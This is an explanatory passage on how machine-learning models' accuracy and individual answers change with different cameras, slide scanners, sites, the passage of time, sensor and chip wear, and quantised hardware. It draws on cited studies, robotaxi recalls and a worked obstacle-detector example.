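Changing the camera can leave a model's average score the same but change many of its individual answers. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a dark room. Each phone photographed on-screen pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks from the same set of angles. The researchers then ran all the photographs through the same image-recognition network.

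The network was right on 59% to 64% of the photographs, whichever phone had taken them. The phones were not interchangeable, despite these similar scores, because for 14% to 17% of the pictures the network was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other. That range counts disagreements among any of the five phones, so swapping one particular phone for another would affect fewer pictures.

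Suppose the construction firm fits a new camera to its site vehicle and repeats the summer test with the same 2,000 obstacles. The detector again finds 1,960, so its score is still 98%. If the 40 it misses are all different from the 40 it missed before, its results differ between the two cameras on 80 obstacles. A driver who had learned which obstacles the detector tended to miss with the old camera would watch for the wrong ones.

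Cidon and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to what happens to an image after the sensor captures it. When they saved the same raw images in four common file formats, accuracy stayed between 53.9% and 55.2%, but 9.7% of the images got conflicting answers. They then converted the raw images with two photo-editing programs to imitate the processing chips in different phones. Accuracy was 50.0% with one program and 54.8% with the other, and 14.1% of the images got conflicting answers.

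Most of the conflicts involved images on which the network had little confidence, so a small difference could change its answer. The network could even label two photos taken a second apart by the same untouched phone as "water bottle" and "bubble", though repeat photos from one phone conflicted much less often than photos from different phones. Training the network further on images that included this kind of variation reduced the disagreement by up to about 75%.

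### A different slide scanner

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue on glass slides, which many laboratories now scan into digital images. Colour and detail vary with the scanner, and staining varies between laboratories. Developers hoped that pathology foundation models, which are large networks that learn general features from big collections of slide images, would cope with these differences. The models turn each small tile of a slide into a list of numbers, and other developers build diagnostic tools on those numbers. *HERO* (2026) explains that if the numbers carry information about the scanner or the stain, every tool built on them inherits it.

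Pathology foundation models can give different results for the same tissue when the scanner changes. Researchers at Lunit, a medical-imaging company in Seoul, found this when they compared several models on slides scanned on more than one machine (*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, 2025). *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tested ten models on an index of robustness to such differences, on which higher is better. The models averaged 0.72. Fine-tuning them to ignore the scanner and stain raised the average to 0.87, and all ten improved.

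Accuracy can fall on a new slide even when the scanner stays the same. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) tested seven foundation models on prostate cancer and found that a tile's features revealed which slide it came from with 81% to 90% accuracy. A diagnostic tool could therefore learn to recognise the slide rather than the cancer, which would be another case of shortcut learning. The models did well on tiles from slides they had seen, but the best reached only 59.7% on tiles from other slides. Altering the images at the time of use, a common remedy, did not solve the problem.

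These figures don't show how many correct diagnoses a laboratory would lose by changing its scanner. The robustness index describes the features, whereas a diagnosis usually combines thousands of tiles from a whole slide. Combining the tiles might cancel out some errors, but a scanner that shifts all the colours in one direction would affect every tile alike. *HERO* points out that whole-slide tests across institutions, on real clinical tasks, are still missing.

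### Do large pretrained models lose less?

When researchers plot many models' accuracy under new conditions against their accuracy under old ones, the points often fall close to a straight line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes this pattern, called "accuracy on the line", as widely observed across training settings and data. If the pattern holds, a model that does better in the old conditions can be expected to do better in the new ones.

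A model that is more accurate in the old conditions loses less accuracy in the new ones only if the slope is above 1. Suppose one model scores 80% in the old conditions and 60% in the new ones, and a larger model scores 90% and 75%. The larger model is 10 points ahead in the old conditions and 15 points ahead in the new ones, which is a slope of 1.5, so it loses 15 points while the smaller model loses 20. With a slope of exactly 1, both models would lose 20 points. With a slope between 0 and 1, the larger model would lose more than the smaller one but would still score higher in the new conditions.

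The networks that D'Amour and colleagues tested fit the favourable case. ResNet-50 lost 50 percentage points of accuracy between ordinary photographs and ObjectNet, while the larger BiT lost 34, which is still a large loss. Two kinds of network are too few to establish a linear trend, and these two differ in both size and training data.

Sanyal and colleagues show that the pattern can reverse, so that the models with the best scores in the old conditions have the worst in the new ones. This requires both wrong labels in the training data and nuisance features, which are details of the input unrelated to the answer. Suppose the annotators of the summer images marked some people as "clear" by mistake. A detector flexible enough to reproduce every label has to tell those images apart from the correctly labelled ones, perhaps by the pattern of the gravel. This may do little harm on summer images,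 where the gravel looks much as it did in training. In snow the gravel looks different, and the detector's answers may change with it. Shortcuts make a reversal more likely, because a model that relies on an easy cue leaves more of the input to act as a nuisance.

The pathology models of 2025 and 2026 give no reason to rely on larger-scale training for accuracy on unfamiliar slides. HistoEncoder, a model trained specifically on the type of tissue being tested, performed best on such slides in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, although its features also most strongly revealed which slide an image came from. Among the general-purpose models trained on larger collections, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* found no consistent relation between the scale of training and performance on new slides.

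The content of the extra training may matter more. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, the test of ten models, performance on three collections of other pathology tasks rose along with robustness. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports a similar gain on most tasks from a small update with public images. The update used matched scans of the same tissue with different stains or scanners, so a model could learn which differences to ignore, something large-scale pretraining had evidently not taught it.

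### Robotaxis on flooded and closed roads

No regulator publishes a robotaxi's accuracy before and after it enters a new city, so road vehicles have no figures comparable to the hospital ones, only records of particular failures. In April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove onto a flooded road, and the water swept it into a creek. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) adds that another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the city about two weeks earlier.

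Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of a software defect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, reported that the software "may allow the vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). NHTSA estimated that all the recalled vehicles had the defect (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026).

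The cause given in these accounts is the software's behaviour at standing water, and the move to San Antonio is not named as a cause in any of them. If every recalled vehicle had the defect, it was also present in other cities, where nobody had noticed it, perhaps because fast roads there seldom flood. The case would then resemble the second version of the obstacle detector, whose miss rate tripled when night rain became more common, though this is an inference, not the regulator's finding.

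On the day of the accident, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, in effect limiting where and when its cars could drive until the software could handle more conditions. It was still working on a full remedy when it announced the recall.

A second recall followed in June. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports several incidents in which the cars drove past ramp-closure signs. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) also attributes this recall to a software issue, which could take cars into closed construction zones at speed.

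Neither recall provides a failure rate, because the reports don't give the number of times the cars met a flooded road or a closed ramp and stopped correctly. Waymo's overall safety record doesn't provide one either. The Los Angeles Times cites the company's own data from 170 million driverless miles, in which its cars did 13 times better than human drivers on crashes involving pedestrians. That figure is an average over all the roads the cars have driven, and very little of that driving was on flooded roads.

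### Which results become public

A robotaxi service that enters a new city without trouble doesn't issue a recall, so a collection of recalls would make expansion look riskier than it is. Research may have a similar bias, because a widely used tool that fails is more newsworthy than one that works as advertised.

For hospital tools, however, Patel and colleagues suspect that their pooled figures are too high, because studies with poor results may be less likely to be published or to report an AUROC. Hospitals may also have little reason to write up a model they tried and abandoned.

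The published cases are a small sample. The review found results for the original sepsis model from only 11 sites, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025, according to Epic figures that Wong and colleagues cite.

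## Why does an unchanged model get worse with time?

Ageing is the loss of performance over time in a model that nobody has altered. It happens mainly because the world changes or the equipment wears out. A hospital may encounter a new data distribution on the first day it uses another hospital's model. If it keeps its own model, the distribution may still change later, without a decision such as a new installation to show when the change began.

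Both causes change terms in the formula for risk, which depends on the distribution P and the model f. P changes when the workers on the building site switch from orange jackets to grey ones, when fewer people work there, or when the manager redefines an obstacle. It also changes when mud covers the lens, because x is the picture that reaches the model, not the scene in front of the camera. A faulty processor or memory chip changes f but not P. The model's file is the same, but the computer no longer calculates the same answers from it.

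*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) lists seasons, ageing sensors and new technology among the sources of distribution shift for road vehicles. Its example of new technology is the electric scooter. Many data sets contain no scooters, so a detector would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian, even though riders move several times as fast.

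### Later years in three dated collections

Holzinger and Colletti found that networks relying on small, informative details lost accuracy fastest. They recorded the losses in a temporal drift matrix, where row i, column j holds the score of a network trained up to the end of period i and tested on period j. Cells on the diagonal use test items from the last period of training that the network has not seen, and cells to the right of the diagonal use items from later periods. The loss from ageing is the average score on the diagonal minus the average score in the cells to its right.

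The networks sorted a collection of 37,921 portraits into male and female. The best convolutional networks, which analyze pictures in small patches, scored 92.8% on portraits from the same period as their training data and about 79% on later years. A small network that wasn't designed to work in patches scored 69.3% and 62.3%. Its accuracy fell about half as much, but it still averaged about 17 points lower on later years. The networks' scores converged only at the longest gaps between training and testing, where all of them were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

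Performance declined much less for networks that sorted scientific abstracts by subject. Their AUROC was 0.97 to 0.98 at first and fell by about 0.03 on abstracts from later years, for every type of network. All of them used the output of a language model that had already learned the vocabulary of many fields. Recognising a topic also depends little on details specific to one period.

So the number of years alone is a poor predictor of how much performance a model will lose. The type of network matters, but Holzinger and Colletti did not compare types at equal sizes, and on the portraits the smallest networks of three types lost less than larger networks of the same type. Size may therefore account for some of the difference between types.

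### Suicide-risk models after two and eight years

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, measured ageing in models that predict whether a patient with a mental-health diagnosis will attempt suicide within a year. They trained models for each year from 2010 to 2020 on records from Mass General Brigham. They then compared each old model with a new one, trained in the same year as the test patients. The loss is

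(AUROC of new model − AUROC of old model) ÷ (AUROC of new model − 0.5).

Guessing would score 0.50. If the new model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the old model has lost 0.03 of the new model's 0.30 advantage over guessing, or 10%. The table gives average losses for four ways of building the model.

| How the researchers built the model | Loss after two years | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|
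| ADAPT, their own method: guard against plausible mixtures of past and present patterns | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Maximin: guard against the worst case among all past years | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Pool the data from all past years | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM: combine the latest year with similar past years | 6.5% | 18.0% |

Maximin's performance fell least over eight years, partly because it started lower. Its average AUROC on patients from its own training year was 0.73, compared with 0.80 for pooling and 0.82 for ADAPT. This fits the pattern in the portraits, where the weakest network was also the steadiest. ADAPT is an exception, since it started highest and still declined slowly. However, ADAPT's inventors ran the comparison, and they used only simple linear models.

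Another test compared old and new Boston models on the same patients at Duke, so the move to another hospital affected both. TransGLM lost 5.7% after two years and 24.8% after eight, while ADAPT lost 2.6% after two. A model trained only on the latest year's data lost 11.5% after two years, probably because one year's data contain many patterns that do not last.

The loss was larger in a study of lending, but the evidence is weaker. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and used it to predict defaults on loans from 2010 to 2018. Its average AUROC was 0.608, compared with 0.661 for a model they retrained every year. By the measure used for the suicide-risk models, that is a loss of about a third. Some of the loss may be due to limited training data, because the unchanged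 model learned from only two and a half years of loans.

### An outdated model or harder data?

The portrait study compared a model's later scores with its own earlier ones, while the suicide-risk study compared an old model with a new one on the same patients. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) points out that these comparisons can give quite different answers. A score may fall because the model is out of date, or because the new data would be hard for any model. If men and women start to wear similar hairstyles, their portraits will be harder to tell apart, even for a newly trained network.

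To separate the effect of harder data from the effect of the model's age, the study divides the old model's accuracy on later periods by the accuracy of models trained in those periods. A ratio of 1 means that a new model would do no better. In the clearest example, a network trained on portraits from around 1970 scored 99% on its own period and 77% on later ones. The ratio was about 0.90, so new models must have averaged roughly 86% on the later periods. Harder data therefore accounts for about 13 of the 22 points lost, and the model's age for about 9.

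Iovine and colleagues also argue that much of the reported gap between old and new periods is delay in adapting, not a complete failure to generalise. The portrait example does not directly support this, because harder data is the main cause there. Their satellite pictures are more relevant. On these, models that the researchers had updated year by year kept on average about 76% of the accuracy of new models, and took about five years to fall below 60% of it. This slow decline suggests that much of what a model has learned stays useful for some years. But this is a workshop paper on two data sets, and 60% is a lenient limit.

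If the owner never updates the model, a permanent delay has the same effect as a loss. The ratio matters when the owner decides what to do, because retraining could recover the 9 points but not the 13.

### How common is ageing?

A claim that 91% of machine-learning models degrade comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, they combined four standard types of model with 32 data sets, making 128 pairs. For each pair, they repeatedly picked a date, trained the model on data from the preceding year, and measured its error some time after that date. They observed degradation in 91% of the pairs.

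The study was, by its own account, the first of its kind, and its result applies more narrowly than the percentage suggests. Fifteen of the 32 data sets were flight delays at American airports and 11 were share prices. The other six covered hospital waiting times and the weather in Basel. All the models predicted a quantity, and none sorted pictures or patients into classes. The researchers also kept only pairs of model and data set that fitted well at first, and only data without abrupt changes. The 91% is a share of these pairs, so it doesn't show how much worse a typical model became.

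An unchanged model on working hardware gives the same answer to the same input, so its risk can change only if P(x, y) does. Vela and colleagues nevertheless conclude that drift in the data can't fully explain ageing. On one data set, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. More likely, the data changed in a way that reduced the neural network's accuracy but not the linear model's. The researchers had checked that the quantity to be predicted did not jump, but its relation to the inputs could still have shifted, which a plot of the quantity alone would not show.

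### Shapes that a yearly average hides

Ageing can be gradual, as when fashions change, or sudden, as when a manager issues a new rule. It can also be seasonal, so a model that fails in January may be accurate again in June. Other changes recur regardless of the season, such as dirt that builds up on a lens until somebody wipes it.

Suppose a version of the obstacle detector misses 1% of obstacles at the start of the year and encounters the same number of obstacles each season. The table shows four possible outcomes for the year.

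| Shape | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Sudden | 1% | 1% | 1% | 7% | 2.5% |
| Seasonal | 1% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 2.5% |
| Recurring: 1% after Monday's cleaning, 4% by Friday | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

If the driver spots nine in ten of the misses, the unnoticed share is 0.25% for the year, half the firm's limit. In winter, however, the share is 0.7% in the sudden case and 0.6% in the seasonal one, both over the limit. The gradual case stays within the limit all year but would exceed it the following summer. The recurring case requires cleaning with a cloth on Wednesdays.

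American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes in October 2015, a real example of a sudden shift. When Xiong and colleagues tested models on patients from 2020, TransGLM scored 0.850 if its training ended in 2016 and 0.833 if it ended in 2015. ADAPT's scores differed less, at 0.869 and 0.863. The researchers had grouped the codes of both systems into broader diagnoses, which may have made the shift smaller.

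Averages also hide changes in spread. Vela and colleagues found that some models' typical error stayed low while the gap between their better and worse results widened with age. Some measures miss ageing altogether. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the true rates. If patients with a predicted risk of 20% now have the injury only 12% of the time, a hospital that treats everyone above 15% will treat many people unnecessarily, even though the AUROC, which measures only ranking, has not changed.

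### Cameras and other sensors that wear

As a camera gets dirty or worn, it produces inputs that the training data lacked, which is covariate shift. Dirt on the lens blurs and darkens the picture, though rain or a wipe may remove it. A scratch is permanent, and may hardly show in daylight but scatter the glare of floodlights across the picture at night. A failed pixel shows up as a dot of constant brightness, which often has little effect on a network's output, but a failed row puts a line through every picture.

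Whether the shift does harm depends on how large a shift the model can handle and how fast the sensor wears. The steering network that Sikar and Garcez tested coped with pictures about 40 brightness levels darker than normal. If a film of dirt darkened the pictures by 4 levels a month, they would be that dark after ten months. Real dirt is patchier, and how fast it builds up depends on the dust, the weather and the cleaning, so an owner would have to measure it on the actual vehicles.

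Sensor drift is a slow change in the reading that a sensor gives for the same true value. With the wheels pointing straight ahead, the steering-angle sensor on the site vehicle might read zero in June and half a degree in December. Each reading looks plausible by itself, so a check for impossible values would not catch the fault.

Lost calibration can change what a picture means even when the picture is sharp. Suppose the camera sits 2 metres above the ground and the detector estimates distance from how low a person's feet appear. The feet of someone 10 metres away are 11.3 degrees below the horizontal. Vibration then loosens the bracket, and the camera tips 1 degree further down. That person's feet now appear 1 degree higher in the picture, where the feet of someone 11 metres away used to appear. As a result, the detector places anyone between 9.2 and 10 metres away outside the manager's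 ten-metre zone, although they are inside it. This is concept shift because the same picture now has a different correct answer, even though nobody on the site has changed a rule.

### Processors that give wrong answers without warning

Processors wear too. Years of heat and current make transistors switch more slowly and can break down the thin metal connections between them. A signal that arrives too late gives a wrong value. When hardware returns a wrong value without reporting an error, engineers call it silent data corruption.

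*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), citing an analysis by Meta, reports that about one in every 1,000 of the company's machines is affected. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives error rates for chips already known to be faulty. The median was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking for ordinary processors and 916,000 for machine-learning accelerators, which are chips built to run models quickly. The accelerator rate is equivalent to one wrong output about every 45 days of continuous checking.

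Neither figure measures how fast chips age. Test escapes are defective chips that passed the manufacturer's tests, so many may have been faulty from the start. The figures do show how rarely a defective chip may show signs of its fault, and a worn chip could be as hard to notice. A single wrong value may also leave the model's final answer unchanged.

Other faults affect every answer. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026), researchers exposed an image-recognition chip to a proton beam. In one run, its first 61 answers were correct, but it then labelled the next 39 pictures "bird", although the test set contained no birds. The answers kept arriving on time and no error appeared in the log. Radiation caused this fault, but one caused by wear would look the same to the user. If the site vehicle's computer reported "clear" 39 times in a row, at one answer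 every 200 milliseconds, the vehicle would travel 39 metres.

Engineers often test how such faults affect a model by flipping single bits in its numbers and watching the output. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) suggests that this test is too mild. The paper reports simulations of a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most large models, that took more than three million hours of computing. Most of the bit-flip errors changed several bits at once, and the errors came in regular patterns across neighbouring calculations.

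### Analogue memory and weights that drift

Ordinary digital memory stores each number as ones and zeros, so a cell can lose a little charge and still read as a one. Some newer chips save energy by using analogue memory, where the exact charge or conductance of a cell represents one of the model's adjustable numbers, or weights. Any drift in the cell changes the weight. This can happen even when no voltage is applied, as *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025) notes, so switching the device off does not stop it.

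Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, measured drift in a type of analogue memory that stores charge on an insulated piece of silicon called a floating gate. They programmed test cells, kept them at room temperature and reread them after 10, 30 and 60 days. As charge leaked away, the current through the cells rose. Part of the rise was common to all cells, and part varied randomly between cells.

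The researchers then simulated how this drift would affect an image-recognition network that scores 93.7% without it. They tried two corrections. One adjusts the voltage used to read the cells, which offsets the part of the drift that the cells share. The other passes sample pictures through the network and uses them to rescale each layer's output.

| Days since programming | Rescaling only | Rescaling and voltage adjustment |
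|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.3% | 92.5% |
| 30 | 86.9% | 92.2% |
| 60 | 59.6% | 91.4% |

With rescaling alone, the network lost 4 points of accuracy between day 10 and day 30, then 27 points in the following month. Steady wear in the hardware can therefore cause a sudden drop in accuracy. A second network, on a harder task, fell from 82.1% to 45.9% in 60 days with rescaling alone, but only to 78.3% with both corrections. Brazzini and colleagues measured the drift but simulated the accuracy, and they did not follow the cells beyond two months.

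Different types of memory drift at different rates. For resistive memory, *VeRA+* (2026) uses a model in which the average drift grows with the logarithm of time. The cells then drift as far between day 1 and day 10 as between day 10 and day 100. A test in the first hour would therefore reveal little about drift over the first month, but the cells would drift little further in the tenth year. Better materials also help. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) reports memory cells that drift much less, though their conductance still varies with the surrounding temperature.

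### Why a random split hides ageing

Engineers commonly shuffle all their data and set some aside for testing. If the data come from several periods, the training and test sets get the same mixture of periods. Neither contains data from the next period, which is the one that matters to the owner.

The construction firm split its summer images in this way, so a test image from the morning of 10 July probably had near-copies in the training set, taken seconds earlier, with the same workers and the same heap of sand. To test for ageing, the firm could train on images from June and July and test on images from August. If the miss rate came out at 3% instead of 2%, the likely reason would be a month of change on the site. But the firm would first have to rule out that the detector was weaker because it was trained on fewer than the original 16,000 images.

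A test on data from the training period can hide a large drop in performance, as the fall from 92.8% to 79% in the portrait networks shows. Guan and colleagues describe a similar result for models that predicted deaths in hospital, using 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models worked well for over a year and then gradually declined. Tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn, was a poor guide to this long-term reliability. Many developers don't check for this kind of decline. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis* reviewed nine studies, none of which considered how changes over time might have affected its model.

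Splitting the data once by date gives only one estimate of how much performance a model loses, and the months after the split may have been unusually stable. Repeating the test from many starting dates, as Vela and colleagues did, shows how the loss varies and how it grows with the model's age. This requires years of dated records, and engineers must preserve the order of events throughout. If they use the later data to choose the model's settings, the test no longer imitates predicting an unseen future.

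Even a long record contains only changes that have already happened. Hospital data from before 2020 could not have shown how a pandemic would affect a model. Old recordings also won't show the effects of wear if the equipment was always new. For example, a firm that replaces its cameras every spring has no pictures taken through a three-year-old lens.

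## What changes when the same model runs on different computing hardware?

A new processor can also change a model's answers even when it works correctly. In December, the construction firm moved its obstacle detector from a workstation to the small computer on the vehicle without retraining it. The two machines use different software to prepare each image, store numbers in different formats and add them in a different order. The firm measured the 98% on the workstation, so the figure applies to the vehicle only if these differences have little effect on detection.

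### One image on two machines

A JPEG file of a photograph from the summer test stores the picture as a mixture of wave patterns, which a decoder turns back into pixels. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of the differences between the systems used to train models and those used to run them, shows that common image libraries decode the same file slightly differently, partly because some use a faster approximation. A pixel with a brightness of 118 on the workstation might come out as 119 on the vehicle.

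The software then shrinks the picture to the network's input size. One method copies the nearest original pixel, and another takes a weighted average of the nearest four. Halfway between pixels with values of 100 and 200, the first method gives 100 or 200 and the second gives 150. A distant pole one pixel wide may vanish with the first method and become a faint smear with the second.

Colour conversion comes next. Many video chips use a compact format that separates brightness from colour, and converting this to red, green and blue doesn't give exactly the same values as decoding the picture directly to those colours. Programmers can also get the order of the colours wrong. If the software sends blue, green and red to a network trained on red, green and blue, an orange safety jacket will be bright blue in the network's input.

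Mistakes in preparing images for a network produce no error message. *ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) measured how much accuracy several image-recognition networks lost to such mistakes on Android phones. Reversing the colours lowered accuracy by 7 to 19 percentage points, and turning the picture on its side lowered it by 21 to 39. Some networks lost up to 20 points when they received brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. That mistake is hard to notice because the picture just looks washed out and the network still gets many answers right.

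The network then carries out millions of multiplications and additions, using the machine's number format and whatever order suits its processor. The software for individual layers can differ too. A pooling layer, for example, might keep the largest value in each pair of neighbours. If a row has seven values, one routine drops the leftover value and another keeps it as a separate value, which shifts the layout of everything that follows. Object-detection networks also enlarge some of their internal maps, either by copying values or by averaging them.

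Finally, the software turns the network's output into a box around each object. A box that runs from pixel 10 to pixel 19 is 9 pixels wide if the software subtracts one number from the other, and 10 if it counts the pixels. The table shows how many points two networks, both based on ResNet-50, lost in *SysNoise* when a single step differed from training. One network names the main object in a photograph and started at 76.4% accuracy. The other draws a box around each object it finds and started at 37.4 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures both how well it finds objects and how accurately it places the boxes.

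| Step that differs | Naming the object | Finding and boxing objects |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding the file | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Resizing, average of several methods | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Resizing, worst method | 1.69 | 3.15 |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Leftover values in pooling layers | 1.24 | 3.14 |
| Enlarging internal maps | – | 1.66 |
| 8-bit numbers | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Measuring the box | – | 2.39 |
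| All of these together | 3.95 | 10.67 |

The obstacle detector resembles the second network, which lost more than a quarter of its score when everything differed at once. That is a worst case, because a real onboard computer might match the workstation at most steps. But the small networks that suit small computers can be more sensitive to these differences. One network designed for a chip with 320 kilobytes of memory lost 9.3 points from the worst resizing method alone.

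Training data can include variation in processing, like any other variation. A ResNet-50 trained with one resizing method scored 76.6% with that method but 72.1% with the least favourable alternative. When the researchers picked the method at random for each training image, the score stayed between 75.8% and 76.4% for all six methods tested. A technique that adjusts the network during use increased the average drop in score from a different decoder from 1 point to almost 5.

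Some layer routines are faulty. Qiu and colleagues tested 8-bit networks with TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones. It offered two versions of each routine, a slow one for checking and a fast one for everyday use. Whole-number arithmetic is exact, so an 8-bit network should give the same answers with either version. With MobileNet v2, the slow version worked, but the fast one gave invalid or constant output because of a fault in one type of layer. MobileNet v3 scored 0% even with the slow version, and the errors peaked at the layers that average neighbouring values. Nobody had reported either fault before, and Google's developers then planned to fix both.

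### Eight bits and the range they cover

A 32-bit format has room for about four billion different values, and an 8-bit format for only 256. Quantisation therefore divides a range of values into equal steps and replaces each value x with the number of the nearest step. In a common version, the range runs from −m to m and

s = m ÷ 127,

q = round(x ÷ s), cut off at −127 and 127.

Here s is the step size and q is the whole number that the computer stores. The software multiplies q by s to get back an approximate value.

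If m is 6, the step is 6/127, or about 0.047. A value of 2.00 is 42.3 steps from zero, so the computer stores 42, which stands for 1.98. Within the range, the error is never more than half a step, or about 0.024.

Engineers can easily find the range of the model's weights from its file, but the values that one layer passes to the next depend on the input. To estimate the range of those values, engineers run a sample of inputs, called calibration data, through the model and record the values that occur.

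Suppose the firm calibrates the detector with summer images, and the values in one layer stay within ±6. On a winter night, a reflective jacket under a floodlight produces a value of 9, which is about 190 steps from zero. The computer cuts it off at 127 steps, which stands for 6, so the error is 3, or about 64 steps. A wet road sign that produces 6.5 also comes out as 6, so the next layer can't use this value to tell the jacket from the sign.

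Calibration data can therefore become inadequate in the same way as training data, even when the training data are fine. If the firm trained a detector on images from both summer and winter but calibrated it only with summer ones, the 32-bit version might work well on winter nights while the 8-bit version might not.

A wider range would avoid the cut-off but make every step coarser. With m at 12, the value of 9 is kept almost unchanged, but the largest rounding error doubles. Qiu and colleagues warn that one outlier in the calibration data can widen the range so much that the steps become too coarse for ordinary inputs. If a single image produced a value of 60, the step would be 0.47 and every value between −0.23 and 0.23 would be rounded to zero. Giving each channel of a layer its own range limits the effect to the channels where the outlier occurs.

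Cutting off large values is sometimes the better choice, because it gives ordinary values finer steps while distorting only a few large ones. In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested PACT, a method that learns the cut-off during training. A cut-off works as long as large values stay rare, which depends on the conditions.

Calibration data are easier to replace than training data because they need no labels. The firm could record one night's driving and recalibrate the detector the next day.

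### Quantising after training or training for quantisation

The firm quantised a finished model, which is called post-training quantisation. In quantisation-aware training, engineers simulate the rounding while they train the model, so the weights adjust to it. This usually preserves more accuracy, but it takes more computing power and requires training data, which a firm that bought its model may not have.

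In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches using conversion tools from Google and Apple. In 10 of 12 comparisons, quantisation changed accuracy no more in models trained for it than in models with standard training. With this training, the average change fell from 0.89 points to 0.05 in one case but rose from 0.20 to 0.77 in another.

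Before the researchers quantised the models, those trained with quantisation-aware training had no consistent advantage on shifted data. The training helps an 8-bit model behave like its 32-bit original, which is little use to the firm if the original misses people at night. It also adapts the model to the range of values in the training data. If that data is all from summer, the winter jacket may still produce values outside the range.

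### The same average with different answers

An 8-bit version of a model can score exactly as well as the original and still give different answers. Hu and colleagues quantised a ResNet-50 that identifies animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. On 8,154 test photographs, its accuracy stayed the same to within a hundredth of a percentage point, but 326 of its answers (4%) changed. Some changes corrected a mistake, some introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong species with another.

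As with a change of camera, the obstacle detector could therefore score 98% on both machines and still miss different obstacles on each.

Most changed answers occur where the model's two most probable answers had similar probabilities, as with the five phones. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between those probabilities was usually the best guide to which answers would change. But on one collection of small photographs, 226 answers changed even though the gap had been over 95 percentage points. All of these came from Google's 8-bit conversion, which suggests a problem worse than ordinary rounding. Training the original model further on the inputs whose answers had changed did not reduce the total number of changes, because other answers changed instead.

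Changed answers are more common in new conditions. The researchers compared original and quantised models on ordinary data and on 42 shifted data sets. In 241 of 294 comparisons, quantisation changed more answers on the shifted data. The largest difference was in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Quantisation changed 14 of its 10,000 answers on ordinary images and 542 on the same images with artificial fog. The fog probably made the network's top two choices nearly tied on more images. If the firm compared its two machines only on summer images, it could therefore underestimate how often their answers would differ in winter.

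This doesn't mean that quantisation does as much damage as the winter. Xiao and colleagues tested networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on versions damaged by noise, blur, weather effects and compression. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy at different precisions, using the quantisation method that was most accurate for this network of those they tested. All the quantised versions had quantisation-aware training.

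| Bits per number | Ordinary photographs | Damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76.6% | 40.4% |
| 8 | 77.5% | 40.1% |
| 4 | 77.0% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 69.8% | 29.6% |

Damage to the photographs lowers the 32-bit network's score by 36 points, and switching to 8-bit numbers lowers it by only another 0.3. Across all the networks in the study, the 8-bit versions lost between 0.2 and 1.1 points on damaged photographs, even though nearly all of them did slightly better than the originals on ordinary ones. An engineer who tested only on ordinary photographs would conclude that quantisation had improved the model. With 2-bit numbers, the loss is serious on both kinds of photograph and larger on the damaged ones.

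Steady answers also matter for a vehicle with a video camera. When Xiao and colleagues used sequences of gradually changing pictures, the 32-bit ResNet-50 changed its answer between consecutive pictures 7.2% of the time, compared with 7.9% to 8.2% for the 8-bit versions.

Quantising to eight bits can do more harm than this. When Hu and colleagues quantised DenseNet-121, another network that identifies animals, it lost 19 points on ordinary photographs with Google's tool and 8 points with Apple's. Their ResNet-50, trained for the same task, had lost nothing with Google's tool. An engineer therefore can't predict the loss from the number of bits alone.

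### Why the order of addition matters

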